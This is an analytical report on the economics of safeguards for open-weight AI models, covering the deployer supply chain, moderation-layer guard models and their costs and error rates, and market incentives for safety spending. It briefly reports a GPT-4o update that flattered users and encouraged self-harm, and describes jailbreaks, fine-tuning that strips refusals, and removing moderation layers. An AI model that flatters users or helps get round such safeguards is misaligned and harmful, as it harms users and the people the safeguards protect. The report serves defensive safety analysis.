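# Market Pressure Toward the Cheapest Acceptable Safeguard in Open-Weight Model Deployment

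## Open-weight models, the firms that deploy them, and where safeguards sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The developer, the organisation that trains the model and publishes its parameters, has little control over what others do with them. The firms that build the model into chatbots, coding tools and search pages are called deployers. They decide which safeguards, or measures meant to stop a model from producing or assisting harm, run in the finished product. Safeguards take money and time, and part of the harm they prevent would fall on people other than the deployer and its customers. One conjecture is therefore that deployers will settle on the cheapest safeguard that customers, platforms and the law allow.

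A large language model's parameters, or weights, are billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little until the model predicts text well. The weights are then stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the whole model without the training data or a connection to the developer. Open source requires more than open weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition, and none came with the account of its training data that the definition requires.

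A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could delete its own upload, but copies that others had downloaded would still work. Similarly, if a safeguard is faulty, the developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

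### From developer to user

Suppose a shoe retailer wants a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries and returns. A developer has trained a general-purpose model and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face, the main hosting platform, where people download weights. A small software company fine-tunes the model, training it further on old customer-service conversations. It then quantizes the result, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and uploads this derivative under a new name. A host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines and sells access to them, loads the derivative and charges by the token, a piece of text usually somewhat shorter than a word. The retailer rents access, writes a page of instructions for the bot and connects it to its website, where a customer asks about a pair of boots.

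The retailer is the deployer here. It may never have dealt with the developer, and it may not know what the software company did to the model. Roles can also overlap. A retailer that ran the model on its own servers would be both host and deployer. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, describes nearly the same chain with different names for the roles. It warns that some responsibilities can end up with no member of the chain, especially when documentation is sparse.

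Intermediaries like the software company are common. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face and found a new layer of organisations that quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the account with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, with 16.4% of the total. It publishes converted copies of models that others trained. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that trains its own models, had 9.6%. Hugging Face (2026) counts more than 113,000 derivatives of the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen models, and over 30% of the Fortune 500 now keep verified accounts on the platform. A deployer can easily end up with a copy that has been converted or modified at least once since the developer tested the original.

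### The size of the market and the capability gap

No one has a full count of open-weight use because firms that run models on their own machines need not report it. The best figures come from gateways, services that pass a customer's requests to many models through one connection. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 31% of tokens on one of the largest gateways in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of November 23, 2026. Closed models, which customers can reach only through a service the developer controls, still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

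The open-weight share has also risen on other gateways, though its level differs. On Vercel's gateway, open-weight models accounted for 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending in July, according to the company's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) gives 56% of tokens and 14% of spending for August, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reports that the token share had passed 70% by October. Large companies have moved later. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports a rise from 7.3% of tokens in July to 30.9% in November on the gateway of Databricks, a data company, which thousands of enterprises use.

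None of these samples covers the whole market. Longpre and colleagues considered measuring usage with OpenRouter data but preferred downloads, because OpenRouter's users are a limited group and its traffic leans toward models that lack an interface elsewhere. Databricks counts only traffic to models that it hosts itself. Token shares are also a poor guide to the number of products involved, since automated agents, which reread long files at every step, sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November. A good deal of traffic also goes straight to hosts rather than through OpenRouter. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts a single host, Fireworks, at over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, more than OpenRouter's daily average in late November. Open-weight models now seem to carry a large part of commercial AI traffic, probably most of it among developers who shop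 around by price, but bring in a much smaller part of the revenue.

Open-weight models are only months behind closed models in ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match scores that closed models reached earlier. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index in October. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven months in the summer, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis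 finds* (2026). Public benchmarks may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

A shoe shop does not need the last six months of AI progress, but the lag matters because of what else the same model can do on request. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

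### Four places for a safeguard

Before training begins, the developer can remove dangerous material from the training data. A model that was not trained on the specialist literature on pathogens can reveal less dangerous information. Casper and colleagues cite a filtering method that used under 1% of the computing power of the training run, though it also removed many harmless documents. Results vary with the kind of harm. Removing whole scientific fields appears to leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge, but removing toxic text has little lasting effect on whether the model produces it. One filtering attempt on gpt-oss had no useful effect. Data filtering offers little to the retailer, whose most likely problem is a bot that insults a customer or helps someone write a scam message.

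Later, in refusal training, the developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests by itself. Fine-tuning alters the same weights that produce these refusals, so it can weaken the refusals even when the new training data are harmless.

A moderation layer is software outside the model that screens the customer's message before the model receives it, the model's answer before the customer sees it, or both. Often it is a guard model, a separate model trained to label content safe or unsafe, such as Meta's Llama Guard. The deployer can tailor the layer to the product. A shoe retailer, for example, could block anything unrelated to shoes. Anyone who controls the software can also remove the layer, which Casper and colleagues call trivial for users with access to the model.

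The remaining safeguards are the written rules in the developer's license and acceptable-use policy (its list of forbidden uses), the hosting platform's terms, and the host's contract. These rules don't change the model, and they work only when a deployer fears losing access or ending up in court.

| Where the safeguard sits | Who pays | Who can remove it | Who can see whether it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
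| Training data | The developer, once | Anyone able to train the missing material back in | The developer; outsiders only if it publishes its data or methods |
| Refusal training | The developer, once | Anyone who can fine-tune or edit the weights | Anyone who tests the exact copy in use |
| Moderation layer | The deployer, or a host that includes it in the price, with every message | Whoever runs the software around the model | The deployer and sometimes the host; users can only guess from blocked answers |
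| Licenses and platform terms | Developers and platforms for enforcement, deployers for compliance | The party that wrote them; a re-uploader may also drop the text | Anyone can read them; few outsiders can check compliance |

Outsiders are losing access to training data in particular. Longpre and colleagues found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. The moderation layer poses a different problem because it is the only technical safeguard that costs the deployer money with every message, and the deployer can switch it off or replace it with a weaker one without customers noticing.

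If the retailer had built its chatbot on a closed model, each message would go to the developer's service. The developer would screen it there and recover the cost in its price. It could also check who its customers are, watch for misuse and cut off accounts. The retailer could add its own filter but could not remove the developer's. Users still talk closed models into harmful answers, and Partnership on AI points out that this arrangement limits outside visibility and concentrates control. But it leaves the decision about basic screening with a handful of companies. When a product moves to an open-weight model, the deployer makes that decision, or a host does if it chooses to.

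### The hypothesis

Suppose the deployer can choose among several safeguards. Each provides a level of protection, P, at a cost to the deployer, C, which includes computing, delay, staff time and sales lost when a filter blocks harmless questions. Each also leaves some expected harm. Part of it, D, falls on the deployer as refunds, lawsuits or bad press. The rest, E, falls on others, such as the victims of a scam message that a stranger wrote with the retailer's bot. The acceptance threshold, T, is the lowest level of protection that the law allows and that customers, platforms, payment firms and insurers will accept. The hypothesis is that the deployer picks the safeguard with the lowest C + D among those with P of at least T. A deployer that counted everyone's losses would minimise C + D + E.

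An example with invented numbers shows how the filter that costs the retailer least can differ from the one that costs everyone least. Filter A costs the retailer $1,000 a month and leaves $5,000 of expected harm, of which the retailer bears $500. Filter B costs $3,000 and leaves $1,000 of expected harm, of which the retailer bears $100. The retailer chooses A because its own total is $1,500 with A and $3,100 with B. When harm to others is included, the total is $6,000 with A and $4,000 with B. If a platform or a court raised the threshold for an acceptable safeguard above what A provides, the retailer would choose B. Pressure to choose the cheapest acceptable safeguard does little damage when the threshold is demanding or a cheap filter works well.

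Gateway data on model choice partly fits this picture. Vercel reports that buyers sort models by what a task needs and then choose by price, that switching takes one line of code, and that three in four of its more active teams changed at least a tenth of their model mix between June and July. This is evidence that deployers respond to price when they buy models, but it doesn't show how they choose safeguards, whose quality is much harder for a buyer to see than the quality of an answer.

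The hypothesis covers firms that economise on safeguards, not people who remove them because they want the harmful output. Partnership on AI likewise separates this second group from reckless users, who act on poor information. Deliberate removal is common. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. But someone who wants instructions for a crime would remove a filter even if it cost nothing to run, so these models are not evidence of cost pressure. Accidents are harder to classify. If the software company's fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals and no one checked, the cause may be thrift, because testing costs money, or ignorance. A stricter threshold would help with thrift, but a firm that did not know about the risk needs a warning or a better default.

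Several findings would count against the hypothesis. Deployers might routinely buy protection well above the threshold even when a cheaper acceptable option is available. They might leave strong safeguards unused even when these add no expense or delay and lose no sales, which would suggest that habit or inattention explains more than cost does. Their choices might stay the same when prices or thresholds change. Or the whole expense might be too small for a firm to notice. A test has to set the threshold beforehand, from a contract, a platform rule or a statute. Otherwise one could explain every strong safeguard by saying that some customer must have demanded it, and no finding could count against the hypothesis.

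## What a moderation layer costs to run

A moderation layer adds computing costs and delay, and it loses the deployer business from people whose harmless messages it blocks by mistake. On a busy product with a small guard model, computing costs about a thousandth of a cent per message. Mistaken blocks can easily cost more than that, so the guard with the lowest computing bill isn't always the cheapest to run.

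### Where screening adds delay

When a customer sends a message to the shoe retailer's chatbot, the software around the model can first pass it to an input guard. The guard returns either a label, safe or unsafe, or a score that the software compares with a threshold. If the message fails, the software sends a stock refusal without running the main model, which saves the cost of an answer. If it passes, the main model writes an answer, and an output guard can check that too, because an innocent-looking question sometimes produces a harmful reply. The testing firm Artificial Analysis notes in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* that some products use only one of the two checks. A single guard can also score a question and its answer in one call.

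The input check need not add any delay, because the software can start the main model at the same time and discard the answer if the guard returns "unsafe". That works for a chatbot that only talks, but an agent that can issue refunds might act before the guard finishes. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement at Uber, where a request must pass the input guard before the agent starts, and the answer must pass the output guard before the customer sees it. Both checks add to the wait, so the team required the guard model to respond in under 100 milliseconds. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which Uber could reach only over the internet, did not consistently meet that limit. The team used an open-weight model on Uber's own servers instead.

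The delay from output screening is harder to hide because most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a guard judges only finished text, the deployer can either hold back the whole answer until the guard has checked it, or show the text immediately and risk the user reading something harmful first. If an answer takes ten seconds to write, holding it back leaves the user looking at a blank screen for those ten seconds.

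Some guards avoid this by checking the answer in pieces. ResponseGuard, which Na (2026) presents in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, rereads the answer at the end of every sentence. Each check takes about 68 milliseconds on one graphics processor (GPU), less time than the main model needs to write the next sentence. In Na's test, ResponseGuard stopped 95% of harmful answers before they finished and held back 88% of the harmful text. At the same setting, it interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers, which few shops would tolerate.

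Kavumba and colleagues built a guard, StreamGuard, to predict harmful content before it appears. They had four language models continue each partial answer several times, scored the continuations with an existing guard, and trained StreamGuard to predict the average score from the partial answer alone. Of 813 unsafe answers, the largest version flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence and missed 4.9% entirely. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless answers in a set chosen to resemble harmful ones.

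### Kinds of moderation layer

Keyword rules are the simplest kind of moderation layer. The software compares each message with a list of forbidden words and patterns, which takes less than a millisecond. Rules miss anything phrased in a new way, and they ignore context, so a rule against "kill" would block a message from a customer who says her new boots are killing her feet.

A small classifier learns patterns from examples. One common design counts the words and letter sequences in a message, gives more weight to rare ones, and feeds the counts to a support vector machine (SVM), a method that finds a boundary between harmful and harmless examples. It runs on an ordinary processor (CPU), without a GPU. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested such classifiers on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.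 They gathered 43,523 harmful and harmless prompts from nine public collections. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, the SVM caught 95.5% of the attacks (its recall). A fine-tuned version of Gemma, a Google model with two billion parameters, caught 97.1% on a GPU.

To measure performance on unfamiliar attacks, Majhi and colleagues trained on four collections and tested on the other five. The SVM's recall fell to 27% and Gemma's to 66.5%. Mamba, a small neural network, still caught 97.5%, so a guard can be cheap to run and still catch unfamiliar attacks, though Mamba needs a GPU. When the team disguised familiar attacks by swapping letters for digits and adding invisible characters, the CPU classifiers beat Gemma by a wide margin.

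One popular way to save money is to run a cheap filter first and send only uncertain cases to a larger guard. Majhi and colleagues built such a chain, with keyword rules, then a CPU classifier, then Mamba. It did poorly on unfamiliar attacks because the CPU classifier labelled 72% of them harmless with enough confidence that Mamba never received them. On familiar prompts, the keyword rules made the CPU classifier's work about 1.5 times as fast but lowered the F1 score from 0.968 to 0.909. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with precision, the share of flagged messages that are actually harmful.

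Guard models such as Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard are language models. They typically receive the conversation and a list of forbidden categories, then write out a verdict and any category violated. Larger guards are not reliably better. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compared 14 guards on 79,331 samples, and a Qwen guard with four billion parameters had the highest recall, at 84%, beating Llama Guard, which has three times as many parameters.

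A guard model can also classify a text without generating a written verdict. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 0.3 billion parameters that reads a text once and scores every category together. It averaged an F1 of 0.877 on prompts, against 0.887 for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, and took 26 milliseconds on short texts, against 426 for Qwen3Guard. Some of that speed gap probably comes from the test set-up, because a Qwen3Guard half the size ran no faster and gained nothing from handling several texts at once, which suggests that the serving software was slowing it down.

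Reasoning guards write out an argument before they give a verdict. The best-known open-weight example is gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), it takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a decision with its reasoning. The retailer could write a page on what counts as a fake product review and start screening the same day. It could change the rule by editing the page, whereas an ordinary classifier would need new labelled examples and another round of training.

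OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning model, and that the time and computing that reasoning takes make it hard to apply to everything on a platform. The company uses small classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look, and its reasoning model sometimes checks that content after the user has already received an answer. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some of OpenAI's launches.

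Na measured the delay. On the same GPU, a reasoning guard with three billion parameters took about 10 seconds per verdict and ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds. The reasoning guard wrote about 238 tokens per verdict, or about 24 a second, which is slow for a model of that size, so better serving software would narrow the gap. The reasoning guard was no more accurate on answers, scoring 76.6 out of 100 to ResponseGuard's 77.3. On users' requests it led by 78.7 to 75.9, mostly because it did better on images. Na's test used fixed definitions of harm, so it did not measure the main attraction of gpt-oss-safeguard, which is that the deployer can rewrite the definition.

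A detector can also sit inside the main model. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that represent what each token means in context. *PGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) describes a small add-on trained to turn these numbers into a risk score without changing the model's answers. The add-on raised the cost of serving text by 3.6%. Running a second large model as a guard raised it to as much as 2.7 times the cost of the main model alone, with about the same accuracy. The accuracy figures are for a main model of nine billion parameters, roughly the size of the separate guards. A separate guard would add proportionally less to the cost of a main model that does far more computing per token.

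Adding a detector like PGuard requires access to a model's internals, so deployers and hosts of open-weight models can use one but customers of closed models cannot. Alibaba's team had to train a separate detector for each main model, so a deployer who switches models every month to follow prices would need a new detector each time. An external guard would keep working after each switch.

Finally, a deployer can send each message to another company to be checked. OpenAI runs a moderation service, and Lakera Guard has a free tier. The deployer can also pay by the token for a general-purpose model to classify the text. This leaves the deployer no guard to maintain, but sending messages over the internet adds delay and gives customers' words to a third party.

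### How the guards compare in accuracy and price

Artificial Analysis worked with NVIDIA, which makes some of the guards tested, to compare specialist guards, OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose models. Each system classified the same 7,232 prompts. ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a public chatbot, supplied 5,083 of them, and WildGuardTest, which mixes synthetic and human-written prompts, supplied 1,699. The other 450 came from XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The firm timed the guards separately on 450 of the prompts, one request at a time.

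The test covered only prompts, so it doesn't measure how well a guard screens answers. The headline score is also a poor forecast for any particular product, because it gives the three sets equal weight, and one XSTest prompt therefore counts about eleven times as much as one from ToxicChat. Artificial Analysis publishes recall separately from the share of harmless prompts that each guard lets through, and a deployer needs both. The firm advises deployers to reach the level of safety they require with as little extra delay and cost as possible. The cheapest-acceptable-safeguard hypothesis predicts that deployers will behave in much the same way.

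The prices here come from *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), which compared 33 systems. None of the three researchers works for a guard vendor. The input-screening test used 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, with no borderline cases. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts and blocked none of the harmless ones. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, a general model prompted to classify the inputs, caught 93.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, but gpt-oss-120b took nearly four times as long.

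Jailbreaks were much harder to screen without blocking harmless messages. Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in the odd formats that attackers use, and every specialist jailbreak detector blocked more than a quarter of them on average. Lakera Guard caught 95% of attacks but blocked 82% of the harmless requests. A free service with that error rate could be very expensive for a deployer whose customers write unusual prompts. The shoe retailer's customers probably don't, so the error rate matters less for it than for a coding tool.

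The table puts the measured prices on one scale. The tests used different hardware and texts of different lengths, so small differences mean little.

| Moderation layer | Time per check | Price per million checks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on a CPU | 3.4 ms | $0.17 | Majhi and colleagues |
| Mamba, 0.13 billion parameters | 24 ms | $6.80 | Majhi and colleagues |
| Fine-tuned Gemma, 2 billion | 49 ms | $13.54 | Majhi and colleagues |
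| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 190 ms | $129 one at a time; $4 in batches | Waibl and colleagues |
| Ministral, 3 billion, as a paid service | 430 ms | $29 | Waibl and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b, as a paid service | 720 ms | $64 | Waibl and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2, as a paid service, checking answers | 1,120 ms | $950 | Waibl and colleagues |
| Reasoning guard, 3 billion | 10,120 ms | about $2,800 (estimate) | Time from Na, hourly price from Majhi and colleagues |

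On a machine that handles one request at a time, a million requests at *t* milliseconds each take 1,000 × *t* seconds, or *t* / 3.6 hours, so they cost the hourly rent times *t* / 3.6. Gemma took 48.5 milliseconds per request. Majhi and colleagues used Amazon's December 2025 rent of $1.006 an hour for a machine with a GPU, which puts Gemma at about $13.55 per million requests. (They print the formula with 3,600, but their prices fit 3.6.) The SVM should cost $0.19 at 3.4 milliseconds, slightly more than the $0.17 they report, so Gemma costs between 70 and 80 times as much. Both prices are probably too low, because the team timed the guards on powerful machines but applied the rent of smaller ones.

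Batching can affect cost more than the choice of guard does. A GPU can check many messages together in little more time than it needs for one. In Waibl and colleagues' test, batching cut the cost of running Qwen3Guard from $129 to $4 per million prompts. A guard with eight billion parameters cost less to run in batches than Gemma did when checking one message at a time. But batching needs a steady stream of messages, which a small operator may not have.

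### The deployer's daily cost

These prices leave out the guard's mistakes. A simple formula includes them:

*daily cost* = *C* + *F* × *v* + *M* × *L*

*C* is the daily cost of computing. *F* is the number of harmless requests the guard wrongly blocks, and *v* is what the deployer loses on each one. *M* is the number of harmful requests it misses, and *L* is the deployer's own average loss per miss. Most misses cost the deployer nothing, because the main model refuses anyway or nobody complains, but a few end in a refund or a lawsuit.

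Suppose the retailer has grown into a large marketplace whose chatbot receives a million requests a day, 1% of them harmful. Each wrongly blocked request costs the marketplace one cent. Guard A catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. Guard B catches 80% and wrongly blocks 1%. The computing prices are roughly those of Gemma for guard A and the SVM for guard B, and all the other numbers in this example are invented.

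| | No guard | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | $0 | $14 | $0.17 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0 | 49,500 | 9,900 |
| Cost of those blocks | $0 | $495 | $99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 10,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Daily cost | 10,000 × *L* | $509 + 500 × *L* | $99.17 + 2,000 × *L* |

If a miss costs the marketplace less than about 1.2 cents, running no guard is cheapest. Guard B is cheapest from there up to about 27 cents, and guard A above that.

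Computing costs have almost no effect on this result. Guard A's mistaken blocks cost 35 times as much as its computing. If both guards ran for free, the point at which A becomes cheaper would move only from 27 cents to 26. In this example, the marketplace prefers B because it makes fewer mistaken blocks.

*L* excludes harm to other people, which the retailer also ignored when it chose between two filters earlier. At ten cents a miss, guard B saves the marketplace $260 a day compared with guard A, however much the 1,500 extra misses harm the victims. A law or contract that made the marketplace pay for more of that harm would raise *L*.

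### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The cost of a wrongly blocked request is the least certain estimate. Some customers will rephrase the question, and others will leave without buying a $150 pair of boots. If each mistaken block costs ten cents, the marketplace would run no guard until a miss cost it 12 cents, and would choose guard A only above $2.65. If each block costs a tenth of a cent, guard A becomes the cheapest option once a miss costs about four cents. Mistaken blocks account for more of the cost difference between the guards than computing does, unless a block costs less than about a thirtieth of a cent.

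The share of harmful requests matters about as much. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, each guard prevents a tenth as much harm while blocking nearly the same number of harmless messages. The thresholds at which B and then A become worthwhile rise tenfold, to about 13 cents and $2.76. A deployer whose customers send few harmful requests therefore has less reason to buy a strict guard, even if each failure would be just as bad.

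Pal and colleagues compared two Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters each. One blocked 4% of a random sample of legitimate requests and let through 7% of adversarial ones. The other, which Uber deployed, blocked 1% and let through 15%. Using the earlier example's figures of one cent per block and 1% harmful traffic, and ignoring computing costs, the stricter model becomes cheaper when a miss costs more than about 37 cents. That is not far from the 27 cents given by the example's invented error rates.

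Majhi and colleagues' figures for familiar attacks favor Gemma, the more expensive guard to run. They imply that the SVM wrongly blocked about 3% of harmless prompts and Gemma about 2.5%. That difference would save the marketplace roughly $45 a day, more than three times what Gemma adds to the computing bill. Gemma also missed fewer attacks, so it would be cheaper overall than the SVM however much a missed attack cost. The example gives the low-priced guard a large advantage only because it assumes that the guard with better recall also blocks more harmless requests, which is not always true of real guards.

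A deployer can't rely on a false positive rate from someone else's test, either. Qwen3Guard blocked none of the 300 clearly harmless prompts in Waibl and colleagues' test. Alibaba's team ran it on two larger collections of requests that they classed as harmless, and it blocked 0.4% of the simple written instructions in one and 13% of the messages from real chatbot users in the other. Some of those blocked messages may have been harmful. Still, with the same guard and computing bill, the marketplace would lose about $43 a day at the lower rate and $1,290 at the higher one.

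The formula also treats every request as a separate event, but attackers try again. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried five wordings of a harmful request would get past guard B at least once 67% of the time and past guard A 23% of the time. B's 80% recall therefore overstates how well it stops persistent attackers.

Computing costs matter much more to small deployers. The price of $14 per million assumes that the deployer pays only while the GPU is working. The original shoe retailer might receive 10,000 messages a day, which would keep the GPU busy for about eight minutes. Renting a dedicated machine around the clock would cost it $24 a day, while guard A's mistaken blocks would cost only $5. Under these assumptions, computing costs more than mistaken blocks for any deployer with fewer than about 49,000 requests a day. The SVM could run on the shop's existing web server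 for almost nothing. A host or a paid service removes most of this disadvantage by sharing machines among many customers. At Ministral's price, 10,000 checks would cost 29 cents.

At $950 per million checks, GPT-5.2's computing would cost more than the marketplace loses to guard A's mistaken blocks. Na's reasoning guard is so slow that it would need about 117 GPUs running day and night to check a million messages one at a time. The formula also leaves out staff time. Uber's team listed permitted and forbidden requests for each agent and observed live traffic before letting the guard block anything. Guard A's computing costs $14 a day, or $420 a month, which would pay for only a few hours of that work.

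A deployer under cost pressure might therefore keep a good guard and relax its settings, which adds nothing to the computing bill and can reduce customer complaints. Qwen3Guard, for instance, has a middle label, "controversial", and the deployer decides whether to block that text. In Kavumba and colleagues' test, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version missed 7.9% of unsafe answers when it counted controversial text as unsafe and 9.6% when it did not. Because protection depends on the settings, someone who knows only which guard a product uses can't tell how much protection it gives.

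## How deployers choose a safeguard, and who decides what is acceptable

Customers cannot see how well a moderation layer works, and a deployer choosing a host or a guard model cannot be sure either. A seller that has spent money on a better filter may therefore struggle to charge more for it.

### Hidden quality and harm to others

The economist George Akerlof described this problem in the market for used cars. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) explains that buyers cannot distinguish good cars from bad ones, and dealers in bad cars can force the other dealers out. The same could happen with filters. Suppose half of all hosts include a good filter, which costs them $300 a month per customer, and half include a poor one, which costs $50. A retailer would pay $400 for the good filter and $100 for the poor one. If it can't tell them apart, it will offer no more than the average, $250. Hosts with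 good filters lose money at that price and stop offering them. Once the retailer realises this, it offers only $100. No host will then sell it a good filter, even though it would have paid more than the filter costs to provide.

Sellers can sometimes get around this by offering a guarantee, which costs much less for the seller of a good car than for the seller of a bad one. A host could promise refunds when its filter fails, but the host and its customers would first have to agree on what counts as a failure.

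Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested how much buyers in such a market benefit from information about the systems on offer. Over ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Each system had an accuracy score and a data-quality score, which indicated how well it would handle new cases. Participants saw neither score, only accuracy, or both. Seeing accuracy alone helped people avoid poor systems, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But even people who saw both scores handed over only about 58% of their predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with handing over all of them.

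The experiment concerned accuracy, which participants could judge after using a system. Safety is harder to judge from experience because failures are rare and often hurt someone else. Still, a single published number, such as recall on an independent test, might let better sellers charge more. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades improved restaurant kitchens and drew diners to cleaner restaurants.

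Better information would not help people outside the sale, such as a stranger who loses money to a scam message. In the earlier example with two filters, the retailer bore only a tenth of the harm that the cheaper filter failed to prevent.

### A model in which competition raises spending

Both arguments predict that deployers will spend too little on safeguards. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, comes to a different conclusion with a mathematical model of an AI supply chain. One provider trains a model and sells access to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot saves them money but occasionally causes an accident, such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency then pays in lost reputation or penalties. The moves come in this order:

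1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

Everyone maximises profit and anticipates the later moves. The model counts safety training in data points, and a firm's cost per unit sold is

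`c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β`

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *k* is the training that the firm adds. The most profitable amount to add is

`k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)`, with `k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))`

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `k*` | Safety training that the firm chooses to add, in data points |
| `k_m` | The total at which one more data point costs the firm exactly what it saves |
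| `n` | The provider's safety training, where 1 means nothing beyond the model's baseline |
| `ρ` | How well the provider's data carry over to the firm's task, between 0 and 1 |
| `b` | The accident penalty: the extra cost per unit sold when the model has only baseline safety |
| `β` | How quickly accidents become rarer as training increases |
| `A` | How strongly the firm's profit responds to its cost per unit |
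| `λ` | What the firm pays for each data point |

Each extra data point prevents fewer accidents than the one before. At a total of *K* points, one more saves the firm βbA / K^(1+β). The firm adds points until that saving falls to λ, which happens at *K* = k_m. If the provider's training already covers k_m points or more, the firm adds none.

If β = 1 and bA/λ is 10,000, then k_m is the square root of 10,000, or 100. If the provider's training is 900 and ρ is one half, that training contributes 30 points and the firm adds the other 70. If the accident penalty quadruples, k_m doubles to 200 and the firm adds 170. If *b* were the whole harm and the firm bore only a tenth of it, as the retailer did, the firm would aim for a total of about 32 and add only about 2 points to the provider's 30.

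Competition enters through *A*. A firm that cuts its accident costs can charge less and win customers from its rivals. It counts all of those sales as a gain, but much of that gain is a transfer from other firms, so each firm invests more than would maximise the industry's total profit. For five firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale where higher numbers up to 1 mean closer substitutes) and β = 1, Tsoy's formulas put k_m about 53% above the level that maximises industry profit. Adding rivals can still reduce safety. Going from two such firms to five lowers k_m by about 17%, because each firm sells less and so gains less from a lower cost per unit.

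The provider pays none of the accident costs. It invests in safety only because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model, and it keeps only part of their gain after bargaining. Suppose it keeps half, charges a flat subscription, and ρ is one half. As long as the firms still add some training of their own, the provider then collects a quarter as much data as would be best for the industry. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more, but each negotiates alone. If the provider trains so much that the firms add nothing, it can collect more or less data than would be best for the industry.

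The result for deployers depends on accident costs coming back to them. Customers in the model never compare products on safety, and safety doesn't need to be visible to them, because the firm still faces a fine or a damaged reputation after an accident. This answers the hidden-quality argument only where someone notices the accident and can trace it to the firm. If a victim never learns which chatbot wrote a scam message, the harm adds nothing to *b*. Tsoy's main welfare measure adds profits to consumers' benefit from the products but leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents. On that measure, the five firms in the example fall about 3% short of the best level.

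Tsoy's analysis fits safety training better than moderation layers. Tsoy assumes that more safety training never makes a model less useful, but a guard that wrongly blocks customers does reduce usefulness. Safety training is also a one-off expense that a larger firm can spread over more sales, whereas a guard costs money for every message. The analysis covers everyday errors but not catastrophes.

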